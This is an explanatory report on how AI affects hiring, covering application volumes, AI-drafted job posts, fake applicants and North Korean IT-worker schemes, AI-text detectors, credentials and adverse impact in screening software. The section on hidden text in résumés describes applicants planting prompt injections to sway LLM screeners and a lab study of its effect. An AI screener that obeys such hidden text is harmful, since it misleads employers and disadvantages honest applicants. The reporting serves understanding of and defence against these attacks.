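### How cheaper applications lead to more of them

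In a hypothetical town, 1,000 people are looking for work and there are 100 vacancies. Each person applies for five jobs, so the average vacancy gets 50 applications. An employer with 20 hours to read them can spend 24 minutes on each. AI then makes applying so easy that everyone applies for 20 jobs.

| | Five applications each | Twenty applications each |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per vacancy | 50 | 200 |
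| Reading time per application | 24 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Chance that an application leads to a job | 2% | 0.5% |
| People hired | 100 | 100 |

If employers choose at random, someone who sends 20 applications while everyone else sends five raises her chance of finding work from 10% to about 33%. Once everyone sends 20, each person's chance is 10% again, but anyone who goes back to five alone has a chance of about 2.5%.

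When employers have less time for each application, they let software reject more applications. Applicants see their odds fall and apply for more jobs to compensate, which increases the volume further.

This loop has a limit, because an application is worth sending only while

chance of getting the job × value of the job > cost of applying.

Suppose a job in the town is worth $1,000 more to an applicant than continuing to search, and her time is worth $20 an hour. If an application takes an hour, it is worth sending as long as its chance of success is at least 2%. The chance falls to 2% when everyone sends five applications. If AI cuts the time to 15 minutes, an application is worth sending with a chance as low as 0.5%, which is the chance when everyone sends 20. She spends five hours applying in both cases, so she uses all the time AI saves to send more applications. If software could apply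 in one minute, everyone would apply for all 100 jobs.

The evidence is weakest for the step from lower odds to more applications. *‘Trust is at an all-time low for both job seekers and recruiters’* (Paoli, 2025) reports a survey of 1,200 US job seekers by the recruitment software firm Greenhouse, in which nearly half said they were submitting more applications that year. That doesn't show that rejections were the reason, and rejections can also make people give up. *The job application got faster. The job search got worse* (Walker, 2026) quotes a careers adviser who sees burnout and "systemic cynicism" among applicants.

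### Weak applicants and the shortlist

In the town, the same people apply more often. An employer may also attract unsuitable people who would not have applied if applying took an hour. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, the screener passed 60 of the 100 who would do well and 140 of the 900 who would not. If another 900 weak applicants apply and the screener is as accurate as before, it passes 140 of them too.

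| | Good applicants passed | Others passed | Good share of shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 applicants | 60 | 140 | 30% |
| 1,900 applicants, same standard | 60 | 280 | 18% |
| 1,900 applicants, 200 places | 46 | 154 | 23% |

If the standard stays the same, an interviewer has to see between five and six people to meet a good one, instead of between three and four. An employer that can interview only 200 people has to raise the standard. If the screener's scores follow a bell curve, 14 more good applicants then miss out on an interview.

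To restore the original shortlist, the screener would have to pass about 8% of weak applicants instead of 16%. A screening tool can therefore become much better at rejecting weak applicants without producing better shortlists.

### Applications per job since 2021

Official US figures cover job openings and hires, but not applications. The available application counts come from job sites and recruitment software firms, which have data only on their own customers and often sell tools for handling large numbers of applications.

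According to LinkedIn data, the number of applicants per open role doubled in the US between spring 2022 and January 2026 (HR Dive) and more than doubled in Britain (City AM, *UK job applicants double amid AI-driven squeeze*).

*Recruiter Productivity* (Perry, 2026) analyses one of the longest detailed series, which comes from the recruitment software firm Ashby and covers 109 million applications for 247,000 jobs. Greenhouse's *The Hire Standard* (2026) uses 161.8 million US applications from the first eight months of this year. HR Dive gives averages from Employ, another software firm. Workday's median comes from *69 Applicants per Filled Role (and the AI Application Flood)* (2026), a blog post by Past the Bots, which sells résumé checks. The October figure for iCIMS is from iCIMS (2025), and the April figure is from BioSpectrum Jobs' *AI Is Reshaping Early Career Hiring Expectations, New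 ICIMS Data Reveals*.

| Firm | What it counts | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | Applications per hire | 121 (early 2021) | 291 (early 2026) |
| Greenhouse | Applications per hire | 249 (January 2026) | 199 (August 2026) |
| Employ | Applications per job | 207 (2024) | 258 (2025) |
| Workday | Applicants per filled job, median | 58 (a year earlier) | 69 (October 2026 report) |
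| iCIMS | Applicants per open job | 33 (October 2025) | 31 (April 2026) |

Application volumes are hard to compare because some firms count applications per hire and others per job, and Greenhouse reports that a third of openings close without a hire. A median is also less affected than an average by a few jobs that attract thousands of people. The mix of customers also affects the figures. On Greenhouse, the smallest companies get 474 applications per hire, while the largest get 171.

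Changes within one firm's data are more informative. Ashby's figure peaked at 319 in late 2024 and has since fallen slightly. iCIMS recorded 11% fewer US applications in May 2026 than a year earlier but 9% more openings, which implies about 18% fewer applications per opening. Workday's figure rose by 19% over the year, so the firms' figures are currently moving in different directions.

### AI and the weak job market

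The number of applications per opening depends on how many people are looking for each job and how many applications each of them sends. AI tools for applicants mainly affect the second number, while a weak job market raises the first.

LinkedIn's comparison starts in spring 2022, soon after the job market turned. In Australia, applicants per role have risen to 1.9 times their early 2022 level. People Matters' *Australian recruiters struggle as talent shortage deepens despite applicant surge* links the tougher competition to layoffs and restrained hiring. *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that monthly hiring in the US is close to its lowest in ten years, excluding the pandemic.

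The 30% in that title compares applications now with those before the pandemic. If it means that each person sends 30% more applications, that would account for a factor of 1.3 in the doubling of applicants per role. The remaining factor of 2/1.3, or about 1.5, would come from more people looking for each job, making that the larger cause. This is only a rough estimate because the two increases were measured over different periods.

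Other figures suggest a larger role for AI. Paoli reports that applications through LinkedIn rose by more than 45% in a year, partly because of AI tools. Users of the employment platform Simplify sent an average of 45 applications in May 2025, compared with 22 a month in 2024, though its users may apply for more jobs than most applicants.

The timing suggests that both easy-apply buttons and LLMs contributed to the rise in applications. Ashby's customers were already getting more applications in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only in November of that year. Easy-apply buttons let people send a résumé to dozens of employers without help from an LLM.

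The number of applications per hire depends partly on how much employers are hiring. In Greenhouse's data, applications stayed flat between January and August 2026 while hires rose by 27.7%, so applications per hire fell by a fifth. Applicants are unlikely to have stopped using AI in those months. Part of the change may be seasonal, but it shows that the ratio can fall without any change in how people apply.

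Greenhouse's chief executive, Daniel Chait, calls this an "AI doom loop". Bronsdon's *The AI Hiring Doom Loop* (2026), a podcast episode with him, reports in its full title that applications are up 239% and hires are down 75%. Taken literally, these figures mean that applications per hire rose almost 14-fold (3.39 / 0.25). Greenhouse's current average of 194 would then have risen from about 14, which is implausible because Ashby's was already 121 in early 2021. The 75% is probably the fall in the chance that a single application leads to a hire. If so, total hires fell by only about 15% (3.39 × 0.25 = 0.85). Greenhouse also sells an AI interviewer as a remedy for high application volume, which is another reason to treat the claim with caution.

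### Job advertisements written with AI

Employers can also flood a market with job posts, as Wiles and Horton found in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (2025). In June and July 2023, a large online labour market offered about half of its new employers, chosen at random, a first draft of their job post, which an LLM would write from a sentence or two about the job. Three-quarters accepted. Most of them left the draft unedited, according to MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts*.

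Wiles and Horton's *More, but Worse* (2024), an earlier draft of the paper, gives detailed results for all 181,962 employers. The table converts them to figures per 1,000 employers.

| Per 1,000 employers | No AI draft offered | AI draft offered |
|---|---|---|
| Published a job | 248 | 304 |
| Applications received | 4,051 | 5,233 |
| Made a hire | 48 | 48 |

The 2025 version reports a 19% increase in posting, slightly less than these figures imply, and a 44% saving in writing time. Both versions found no increase in matches. In the table, applications per successful employer rise from 84 to 109, so an AI tool that only employers had reduced an applicant's odds by more than a fifth.

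Wiles and Horton give two reasons. First, the tool attracted employers who were less serious about hiring. Wiles told MIT Sloan that some only wanted to see who was available, and employers who were offered the tool contacted 1.35 applicants per post for an interview, compared with 1.60 for those who weren't. Second, AI made the posts more generic. An employer who needed a programmer with four years of experience in two particular languages might advertise for an experienced go-getter with a background in software.

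The totals can't show how much harm the generic wording did. If the 56 extra posts led to no hires and the other posts did as well as before, about 16% of posts would lead to a hire, compared with 19% without the tool, which is almost exactly what happened. The 2024 draft concludes that the tool also made hiring less likely for jobs that employers would have posted anyway, but that could be true only if some of the extra posts led to hires.

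When AI began drafting job posts, applicants lost a signal, much as employers did when LLMs began writing cover letters. Before AI, employers who spent more time on a post usually wrote a longer one, so applicants could take length as a sign that the employer was serious. The AI drafts were all about the same length. Wiles and Horton estimate that, per post, the time applicants wasted was worth six times as much as the time employers saved.

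The draft counts 106,565 extra applications to employers who were offered the tool. Some applicants might otherwise have applied for other jobs on the site, so this figure may overstate the extra work. The experiment also covers only first-time employers in an online market and an LLM from 2023.

Employers elsewhere also post jobs they aren't trying to fill. Walker cites internal Greenhouse data in which these "ghost jobs" make up 18% to 22% of posts in a typical quarter. If one post in five is a ghost job, an applicant has to send 25 applications to reach 20 real vacancies.

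### Hidden text in résumés

Some résumés contain hidden text meant to sway AI screeners. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026) reports that researchers found it in about 1% of a sample of 200,000. They did not test whether it helped anyone get hired. Some applicants may not have known the text was there, so an employer that treats every case as cheating could wrong some of them.

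In Greenhouse's survey, 41% of US job seekers said they had used hidden text. The count of actual résumés is better evidence, because respondents may have understood the survey question differently. However, the résumé sample goes back to 2019 and hidden text has become more common since, so the current share of résumés containing it is probably above 1%.

*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory test in which the advantage of prompt injection vanished as more applicants used it. Like sending extra applications, it helps those who do it by hurting the chances of those who don't. The test used ten invented résumés for one job, so it can't show how large the effect would be in real hiring.

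### Caps, fees and signals of interest

One way to reduce the volume is to limit how many applications each person can send. In the invented town, a cap of five would restore the 24 minutes of reading time and leave the number of hires unchanged. Applicants using AI would spend 75 minutes applying instead of five hours.

A cap is hardest on people who can't easily predict which employers will want them, such as those changing careers. Anyone who applies for a ghost job also loses one of their five applications. A job site can't enforce a cap on applications sent through other sites. An employer could instead close each vacancy after the first 200 applications, but that favours people whose software applies within minutes.

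An application fee would discourage people from applying to many jobs without setting a fixed limit. In the town, a $15 fee would bring the cost of an application back to $20 and the number per person back to five. Each person would pay $75 in fees, and nine in ten would still have no job. The fee would be hardest on people with little money, however well they suited the work, so it would work poorly as a costly signal.

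Employers can instead require applicants to spend time on an application, for example by doing an AI interview. In micro1's experiment, applicants spent about 53 hours on these interviews for each hour that recruiters saved. A written task takes applicants less time, but an LLM may be able to do it for them.

Wiles suggests charging employers for AI-written job posts, perhaps ten cents or a dollar each, though the proposal is untested. The AI draft saved about 3.6 minutes, worth $1.20 at $20 an hour, so a ten-cent charge would leave most of the saving and a dollar would remove most of it. Either amount is trivial for an employer that intends to hire, so the burden would fall mainly on those that don't.

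Making entry harder is not always an improvement. Wiles and Horton's 2024 draft cites a study by Filippas and colleagues, which found that when entry to an online labour market was subsidised, the financial benefits to workers outweighed the cost of the extra searching.

With interest signals, people can apply wherever they like but can mark only a few applications as serious. The American Economic Association runs such a scheme for new economists, who can each send two signals. If each applicant in the town could send two signals, the average employer would receive 20 marked applications out of 200. It could spend half an hour on each of those and still have more than three minutes for each of the other 180.

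If each applicant can send only two signals of interest, a signal sent to one employer can't be sent to another, even with AI's help. These signals could therefore replace the tailored letter as a sign of interest. But applicants need to know where they have a realistic chance, so the scheme favours those with good advice. Others may waste both signals on famous employers that receive hundreds of them. Employers may also assume that anyone who didn't send them a signal is uninterested.

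Of the three, interest signals look the most promising because they direct employers' attention without charging applicants or stopping them from applying. A shared signaling scheme is easier to run for new economists, who look for work at the same time each year and know most of the employers. It is unclear how well such a scheme would work on a job site where people apply all year round.

Better information could also reduce applications to unsuitable jobs. LinkedIn shows members how well their skills match a job, and it told Fortune China (2026) that the tool had reduced US Premium members' applications to poorly matched jobs by 10%. If half of their applications were poor matches, the total would fall by only 5%. Match ratings burden applicants less than a cap or a fee because people can ignore them, but a mistaken rating could discourage a suitable applicant.

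### The case that automation relieves the overload

Ashby's data suggest that recruiters are coping. The average recruiter made 4.5 hires a quarter in early 2023 and 7.3 in early 2026, although applications per hire were close to their peak. The time to fill a job has been steady since 2023, and successful applicants spend about as long in interviews as they did in 2021. Ashby (2026) found that recruiters in Europe, the Middle East and Africa have also largely handled the extra applications.

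Ashby, which sells AI-assisted review of applications, gives it some of the credit. Other changes may have contributed. Companies laid off recruiters, which left those who remained with more vacancies each, and hiring also picked up.

A recruiter who makes 7.3 hires a quarter, with 291 applications per hire, receives about 2,100 applications in that time. Recruiters in software hiring spent 31 seconds on each application, and at that pace reading them all would take about 18 hours. At six minutes each, it would take about 210 hours, or roughly 40% of a recruiter's working time. Without AI, recruiters can therefore skim every application but can't read them all carefully.

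Rising application volume is the best argument for automation. An LLM can read every application in full, even as the number grows. This could help suitable people whom a hurried recruiter would have missed, provided the software assesses them well.

Employers' opinions partly support this. Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026) reports a Greenhouse poll of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers. In the poll, 54% said AI interviews let them evaluate more candidates than they could screen manually, and 40% said they had found strong candidates they would otherwise have missed. But in another survey, which Walker cites, only 21% of recruiters were "very confident" that their systems weren't rejecting qualified people.

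Perry also argues that selection has improved, because the share of interviewed candidates who get an offer is now higher than in 2021. This conflicts with other figures in the same analysis. Employers interviewed about 11.6 people per technical hire in 2021, so at least 8.6% of interviewees must have received an offer, compared with the current rate of 7.3%. The two measures may cover different groups of candidates, but they don't establish that employers now choose better people to interview.

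Automation also doesn't change the number of jobs. If software reads every application in the town, 900 of the 1,000 people still don't find work, and each person still gains by sending more applications than the others. Employers may also do less to discourage unsuitable applicants once reading their applications takes almost no effort.

Some employers may respond to the volume of applications by hiring through referrals instead. The World Economic Forum's *In the age of AI, are human connections the new hiring advantage?* (2026) describes a return to this practice, which would hurt people without contacts. In Ashby's data, though, referrals fell to about 17% of hires by early 2026, while direct applicants rose from 38% to 52%.

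Employ's data on outcomes after hiring are hard to interpret. The share of new hires still employed after three months fell from 93.9% in 2024 to 84.6% in 2025, which suggests worse matches, but first-year turnover also fell, from 23.7% to 12.1%. If 15.4% of a group leave within three months, its first-year turnover can't be 12.1%, so the two measures must cover different people or define leaving differently. Neither measure compares employers that automated their screening with those that didn't.

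## Checking identity, authorship and skill

An employer with doubts about an application may be asking whether the applicant is who they claim to be, whether they produced the work, or whether they can do the job. These questions can have different answers. A joint government warning, *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), notes that many people who apply under false names are highly skilled. An applicant who is honest about their identity may have had an LLM write their entire letter. Someone who wrote their own letter may still be bad at accounting.

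### What a new employer can check

The table compares eight kinds of evidence from the position of an employer who has never met the applicant.

| Evidence | Who produces it | What the employer can check | How AI changes its cost | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé | Applicant | Employers, dates and licences, one at a time | Almost free to write and tailor | Employer, who has to check it |
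| Portfolio | Applicant, perhaps with help | That the work exists, and whether the applicant can explain it | Much cheaper to produce | Applicant, then whoever questions them |
| Reference | Someone the applicant names | Whether the referee really works there | Cheaper letters and more convincing fake referees | Referee and employer |
| Certificate | School, licensing body or training firm | Whether the issuer confirms it | Cheaper to forge, and unsupervised exams are easier to pass | Applicant, who pays for the course |
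| Platform work history | Platform and past clients | Jobs and ratings, but not who did the work | Cheaper work makes a record easier to build | Applicant, often over years |
| Supervised work sample | Applicant, while the employer watches | Who did the work and with which tools | Little change for applicants, but employers need new tasks | Both, in time |
| In-person interview | Applicant and interviewer | Whether the face matches the ID, and how the person answers | Cheaper to prepare for, hard to fake | Applicant travels, employer provides staff |
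| Paid trial | Applicant, on real work | The work itself, and the worker if on site | Little change on site, but cheaper to fake remotely | Employer pays, applicant may need time off |

AI has most affected the material that applicants prepare alone. A supervised test is still hard to fake, but an employer can't give one to 1,000 people, so it has to use weaker evidence to decide whom to test.

### Fake applicants and stand-ins

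The best-documented cases of false identity come from US prosecutions. From about 2021 to October 2024, a group that included North Koreans used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get remote jobs at over 100 US companies, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. The companies posted laptops to what they thought were their employees' homes, where accomplices kept them running so that workers overseas could control them remotely. The scheme earned North Korea more than $5 million. Two of the accomplices got prison sentences of nine years and nearly eight years.

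Greig (2026) reports in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* that prosecutors charged two more Americans in October 2026 with helping North Koreans earn over $3 million from about 70 companies.

In *People, Process, Personas*, the security firm Nisos describes another group, 22 operatives whom it links to North Korea with high confidence. They sent at least 166,893 applications in about nine months, or about 28 a day each, and received at least 76 job offers. Lagonsin (2026), in *North Korea IT fraud cell flooded US firms with 167,000 bids*, adds that they took part in more than 21,645 interviews.

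That is about 13 interviews per 100 applications, though some were probably later rounds for the same job. Greenhouse's chief executive says only about five in 100 applications reach an interview, so the group's AI-generated résumés, which mirrored the job descriptions, seem to have worked well. The group did badly in the interviews by comparison, getting one offer for every 285 interviews. Nobody knows how often the interviewers suspected fraud and how often they preferred someone else.

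The operatives also gave references for each other. An employer that rang the number on the application could have reached another member of the group. Finding the former employer's number independently would be safer.

Operatives also use AI during interviews. Nisos found software that coached them while they talked, and Fortune (2025) reports that the security firm CrowdStrike found North Korean applicants using AI to mask their faces on video calls. KnowBe4's *FBI Issues Guidance on Thwarting North Korea’s Fraudulent IT Schemes* quotes an FBI tip to ask the person to wave a hand in front of their face, which may make a generated image glitch. This test will presumably stop working as the software improves.

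Applicants can also deceive employers without altering video, by having someone stand in for them. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) warns that North Koreans now pay Americans to appear on camera, attend interviews and take drug tests for them. Some get the job and then subcontract the work to freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria. An identity check before the offer can't catch a switch made afterwards, so the employer also has to check that the person who turns up for work is the one it interviewed, for example by comparing images from the two occasions.

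### How common fake applicants are

These cases show that the problem is real, but not what share of applicants are fake. The closest we have to a rate for ordinary applicants is from a Gartner (2025) survey of 3,000 job candidates, in which 6% admitted to interview fraud, either posing as someone else or having someone pose as them. Some candidates may have lied, and the figure doesn't measure how many interviews were affected. Gartner's often-repeated claim that one in four candidate profiles will be fake by 2028 is a forecast.

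Other figures measure suspected fraud. Pindrop, which sells fraud detection, reviewed the first 541 applications for one of its software jobs and flagged 101 as potentially fraudulent. *Half of remote IT job applications now carry North Korean fraud patterns* (Gerut, 2026) reports an estimate by the identity-checking start-up Endorsed that 47% of applications for remote IT jobs in the US show patterns associated with North Korean fraud, up from 11% in the third quarter of 2024. Endorsed hasn't confirmed that these applicants are North Korean or even fake. Flagged applicants often claim to live around Dallas, to have studied at the University of Texas at Austin and to have worked for a big technology company. Endorsed's co-founder Kevin Fu also fits this description. The firm's chief executive says that such details alone should never be enough to raise suspicion, and that the software also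 examines devices, networks and behaviour.

Even a correct count of fake applications would overstate the number of fake applicants. At the rate Nisos found, one operative sends about 7,600 applications in nine months, while an honest applicant might send 100.

In *Identifying and Preventing Fraudulent Engineering Candidates*, Valencia and Boychenko (2025) report 80 confirmed cases of fraud in two months, but the fraud rate can't be calculated without the number of genuine applicants.

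Surveys of employers can make deepfakes in interviews seem more common than they are. SHRM cites a 2025 Greenhouse survey in which 18% of hiring managers said they had caught someone using a deepfake in an interview. If each manager had interviewed 50 people and caught every deepfake, a rate of 0.4% of interviews would produce that figure (1 − 0.996⁵⁰ ≈ 0.18). The true rate could be higher, since managers presumably miss some.

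### Detecting AI-written text

Authorship is harder to check than identity because there is no document to compare the text with. Employers can run the text through a detector, but detectors sometimes label human writing as AI (a false positive) or AI writing as human (a miss).

Some older detectors use perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. If the model typically gave each next word a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. LLMs tend to write predictable text, so these detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of AI writing. Newer detectors learn from examples. The commercial detector Pangram trains on human texts alongside closely matching LLM versions, according to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026).

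Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on several kinds of writing, including résumés. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the same three commercial detectors on AI text and on 495 passages written by people before ChatGPT. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports a test of Pangram on scientific abstracts that an LLM had rewritten, which is closer to what many applicants do with a résumé. The table includes figures from the first two tests as reported by The Decoder and the Becker Friedman Institute's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025).

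| Test | Detector | Human texts labelled AI | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Pangram | Almost none | At most 2% |
| Jabarian and Imas | Open-source (RoBERTa) | Up to 78%, depending on the kind of text | |
| Epoch AI, simple prompts | Pangram and GPTZero | 0 of 495 | At most 0.7% |
| Epoch AI, simple prompts | Originality.ai | 19 of 495 (3.8%) | At most 0.7% |
| Rewritten abstracts | Pangram | 1 of 5,000 (0.02%) | 26.5% to 45.2%, depending on the field |

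The best detectors now rarely label human writing as AI-generated, at least on the kinds of text in these tests. They still miss much of the AI writing that starts from a human draft, and Epoch AI found that detection rates also fell when an LLM imitated a particular author's style. A "human" result for a cover letter is therefore weak evidence that the applicant wrote it unaided.

Employers may not need a specialised detector for much longer. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that the strongest general-purpose LLMs match trained detectors, with almost no false positives. One of them, Sol, costs $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram.

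### When detectors accuse honest applicants

Small error rates add up when applicants write several answers. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found this with university applications, and that false positives rose sharply if "mixed" verdicts counted as AI. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one honest text in 1,000. An honest applicant who writes five answers then has a 0.5% chance of at least one false flag. If the employer also counts "mixed" verdicts and the error rate rises to 1%, that chance becomes 4.9%, so about 49 of every 1,000 honest applicants would be wrongly flagged instead of five.

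Detectors may also wrongly flag some groups of writers more often than others. Several studies cited in *Style as a Confound* (2026) found this for non-native writers of English, probably because these writers tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences. The pattern depends on the language and the detector. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native writers of Czech were on average less predictable than those by native writers, the opposite of the English pattern. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes only anecdotal evidence of a similar problem for autistic writers.

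The detection company Turnitin has reported that its tool treated native and non-native writers of English differently only on texts under 300 words. Many answers on application forms are shorter than that.

An applicant accused of using AI has little specific evidence to challenge, because a detector gives only a verdict and a score, whereas a plagiarism checker can show the copied passage. An employer that has banned AI could at least give the applicant a chance to respond by asking them to talk through the answer or write a similar one under supervision.

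Rules that allow some AI help are even harder to enforce, because a detector would have to distinguish a letter that an LLM only polished from one that it drafted and the applicant then polished. The study of peer reviews concluded that policies of this kind can't currently be enforced.

### Recruiters who suspect AI

Recruiters who rely on their own judgement may reject more honest applicants than a good detector would. In the November 2026 survey, 90% of recruiters said they had turned away real candidates they took for AI, but this supports the claim less strongly than it seems to.

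The figure comes from Greenhouse's poll of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers, which also asked about AI interviews, which the company sells. The respondents were in the US, Britain, Ireland, Germany and Australia, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026). Kitson (2026), in *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications*, reports that 89% of the 500 respondents in Britain and Ireland believed they had turned away real candidates because the applications "seemed fake or AI-generated".

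The survey is better evidence of recruiters' worries than of their mistakes. It measured what they believed, and they seldom find out who a rejected applicant really was. A recruiter might have answered yes because of one such case in their career. The wording also combines identity with authorship. A real person who used ChatGPT is not fake, but their application is AI-generated, and a recruiter might reject it deliberately.

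Applicants have begun to respond to the suspicion. The title of Cawley (2026), in *Neither side thinks hiring is working*, describes young job seekers rewriting their CVs because they worry about sounding like AI. The Authors Guild reports the same behaviour among professional writers. But LLM screeners have tended to prefer text written by LLMs, so the polish that gets a CV past the software could put off the recruiter who reads it next.

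### When AI-assisted work is the applicant's own

Suppose the manufacturer's accounts staff use an LLM to match invoices with payments. The manufacturer can buy the LLM for anyone it hires, so an applicant who uses it in a test is working as she would in the job, and it would be odd to call this cheating. If her brother does the test for her, it is cheating even if the answers are identical, because he won't be doing the job.

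The test still has to show what the applicant contributes. If the LLM alone matches 46 of 50 invoices correctly, an applicant who hands in the same 46 has shown very little. An applicant who corrects three of the errors and can explain how she found them has shown a skill the employer needs. A short exercise without AI, like Applied Intuition's, could also check whether she knows enough bookkeeping to notice when the LLM is wrong.

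An AI-written answer doesn't help an employer judge an applicant's effort or interest, even if the job involves heavy use of AI. Employers therefore have to decide what they want a piece of work to show, and tell applicants which tools they may use. SHRM's *When Candidates Can Fake Skills in Real Time* argues that AI use has become an expected part of hiring and that assessments have to be redesigned to account for it.

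### The return to supervised assessment

Many employers have responded by adding human interviews. According to Employment Practices Solutions, more than half the employers in Greenhouse's 2026 survey had done so. In the British and Irish results, 90% of respondents had changed their process because of fake or AI-generated applications, and 49% of those had added a human interview, or about 44% of all respondents. The "more than half" figure may also count only employers that had changed their process.

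In an earlier Greenhouse survey, reported by TechIntelPro, 39% of hiring managers said they were holding more in-person interviews to check that applicants were genuine. Cisco and Google are among the companies bringing them back, according to The Decoder, which cites the Wall Street Journal. But Cisco's subsidiary ThousandEyes moved towards take-home tests after candidates cheated in live ones.

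Greenhouse's chief executive, Daniel Chait, told Kitson's publication that more human interviews "can't close that gap" when so few applicants reach one. He wants employers to offer everyone an AI interview. His concern about capacity is reasonable, since shortlisted candidates in Britain and Ireland already wait an average of 19 days for a first interview. But an AI interview taken at home doesn't establish who is speaking or whether they are getting help. Employers could use AI interviews to see more applicants in the early stages, then give finalists a supervised test.

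Meeting candidates in person mostly shows who did the work that day. It doesn't improve the questions, and an unstructured interview predicts job performance poorly wherever it takes place. None of the employers and surveys above compares the job performance of people hired before and after the return to supervised assessment, so the case for it is based on older research and common sense.

For the accounts job, the manufacturer could invite its last five candidates to the office, check their identity documents, give each an hour to reconcile a set of accounts with the firm's own software, and then ask them about two or three of their decisions. This would address all three questions in one morning. The firm would still need to check on the first day that the new employee is the person it tested, because the joint government alert warns that North Korean workers have used stand-ins even for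 in-person contact.

### What a signed credential proves

Digitally signed certificates could make some checks much cheaper. A college creates a certificate, such as "Maria Lopez passed Intermediate Bookkeeping in June 2025", and signs it with a private key that only the college holds. Software uses the college's public key to verify the signature. If anyone changes the certificate, even just the date, the check fails. An employer could verify 1,000 certificates in seconds without ringing the college.

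The signature proves that whoever holds the college's key issued exactly this record. The employer still has to know that the key belongs to a real college, because a diploma mill can sign certificates too. It also has to confirm that the person in the interview is the Maria Lopez in the record.

A genuine issuer can also sign something false. Nisos believes the North Korean group obtained real driving licences from state agencies by fraud and then altered the photographs. A signature covering the photograph would expose the alteration, but not the original fraud. A college would likewise sign a certificate for someone whose friend had taken the exam in their place.

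Even a true credential may not predict performance. If every employer signed its former employees' work histories, applicants could no longer invent jobs, but employers could still learn little about how well someone works from a truthful record of ten years' experience. Signing is most useful where the fact itself matters, as with a nurse's licence, or where the certificate comes from a supervised test known to predict performance.

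### Who pays for stricter checks

In-person assessment is expensive for people who live far away. Suppose a distant finalist spends $250 on travel and loses $150 in pay, while a local one spends $50 in money and time. If each has a one-in-five chance of an offer, the expected cost per offer is $2,000 for the distant applicant and $250 for the local one. This difference is unrelated to ability, so willingness to bear the cost of attending is a poor signal of ability. The employer could remove most of the difference by paying distant finalists' costs, but while it could afford this for five people, it couldn't for a shortlist of 200.

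Travel can also be difficult or impossible for some disabled applicants, and remote checks can cause problems too. Someone with limited movement in their arms may be unable to wave a hand in front of the camera. The joint alert lists refusing video meetings as a warning sign, but an applicant may have a medical reason for refusing. An employer can offer another way to prove the same thing, such as an identity check at a local office or a supervised test with more time.

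First-time applicants have few references and no work history to verify. Their professional accounts may also be new, like many of those the Nisos operatives created. But the FBI says North Koreans now rent accounts with years of genuine activity. A filter that rejects new accounts would therefore exclude many school-leavers and miss fraudsters who rent older ones.

The FBI warns that aggressive controls are unusually likely to filter out qualified applicants. It advises against using lists of suspicious names, partly because the real owner of a stolen identity may be looking for work too. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, recommends applying the same checks to everyone in similar jobs and recording objective signs, such as inconsistent identity data or an unexplained location. Employers can also leave the more demanding checks until the final stage, when fewer applicants remain and a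 recruiter has time to hear an explanation.

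## Repeated rejection, group disparities and the law

An applicant wrongly rejected by one employer can apply to another. This helps less if both employers use the same screening software, and less still if the software tends to reject people of the applicant's race, sex or age. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" to describe many employers relying on the same or similar screening algorithms. The first large study of such software in real use found signs of both repeated rejection and group disparities at a single vendor.

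### How pooling jobs can hide adverse impact

When a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, US regulators count the gap as adverse impact only if it is also too large to attribute to chance.

Suppose the manufacturer's screener passes 60 of 100 white applicants for accounts jobs and 42 of 100 Black applicants. The ratio is 42/60, or 0.70. The usual test for chance divides the gap between the pass rates by its standard error:

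z = (0.60 − 0.42) / √(0.51 × 0.49 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 2.5.

Here 0.51 is the pass rate for both groups combined. A z above 1.96 counts as significant, so the screener has an adverse impact on Black applicants. If the screener had passed 6 of 10 white applicants and 4 of 10 Black ones, the ratio would be even lower (0.67), but z would be only 0.9. An employer with few applicants can therefore learn little from the rule.

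The manufacturer also uses the screener for warehouse jobs, where the gap is tiny.

| Job | White applicants passed | Black applicants passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 60 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 0.70 |
| Warehouse | 60 of 100 | 58 of 100 | 0.97 |
| Both together | 120 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 0.83 |

An audit that pooled the two jobs would find no adverse impact, although nothing has changed for the Black applicants who want accounts jobs.

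### Four million applications to one vendor

Bommasani and colleagues did both calculations with pymetrics' records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Across all positions, the vendor's models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, who had the lowest rate of the four main groups. The ratio of the two rates is 0.90, well above the threshold. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published a similar result.

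The results were worse when broken down by position. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 82 (10.6%) had an adverse impact on them, even after correcting for the number of tests. Those 82 positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants, while 14.74% of applications from Asian applicants went to positions with an adverse impact on Asian applicants. If the models had recommended both groups at the best group's rate in those positions, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward. Adverse impact by gender was much rarer and affected women in 17 positions and men in one.

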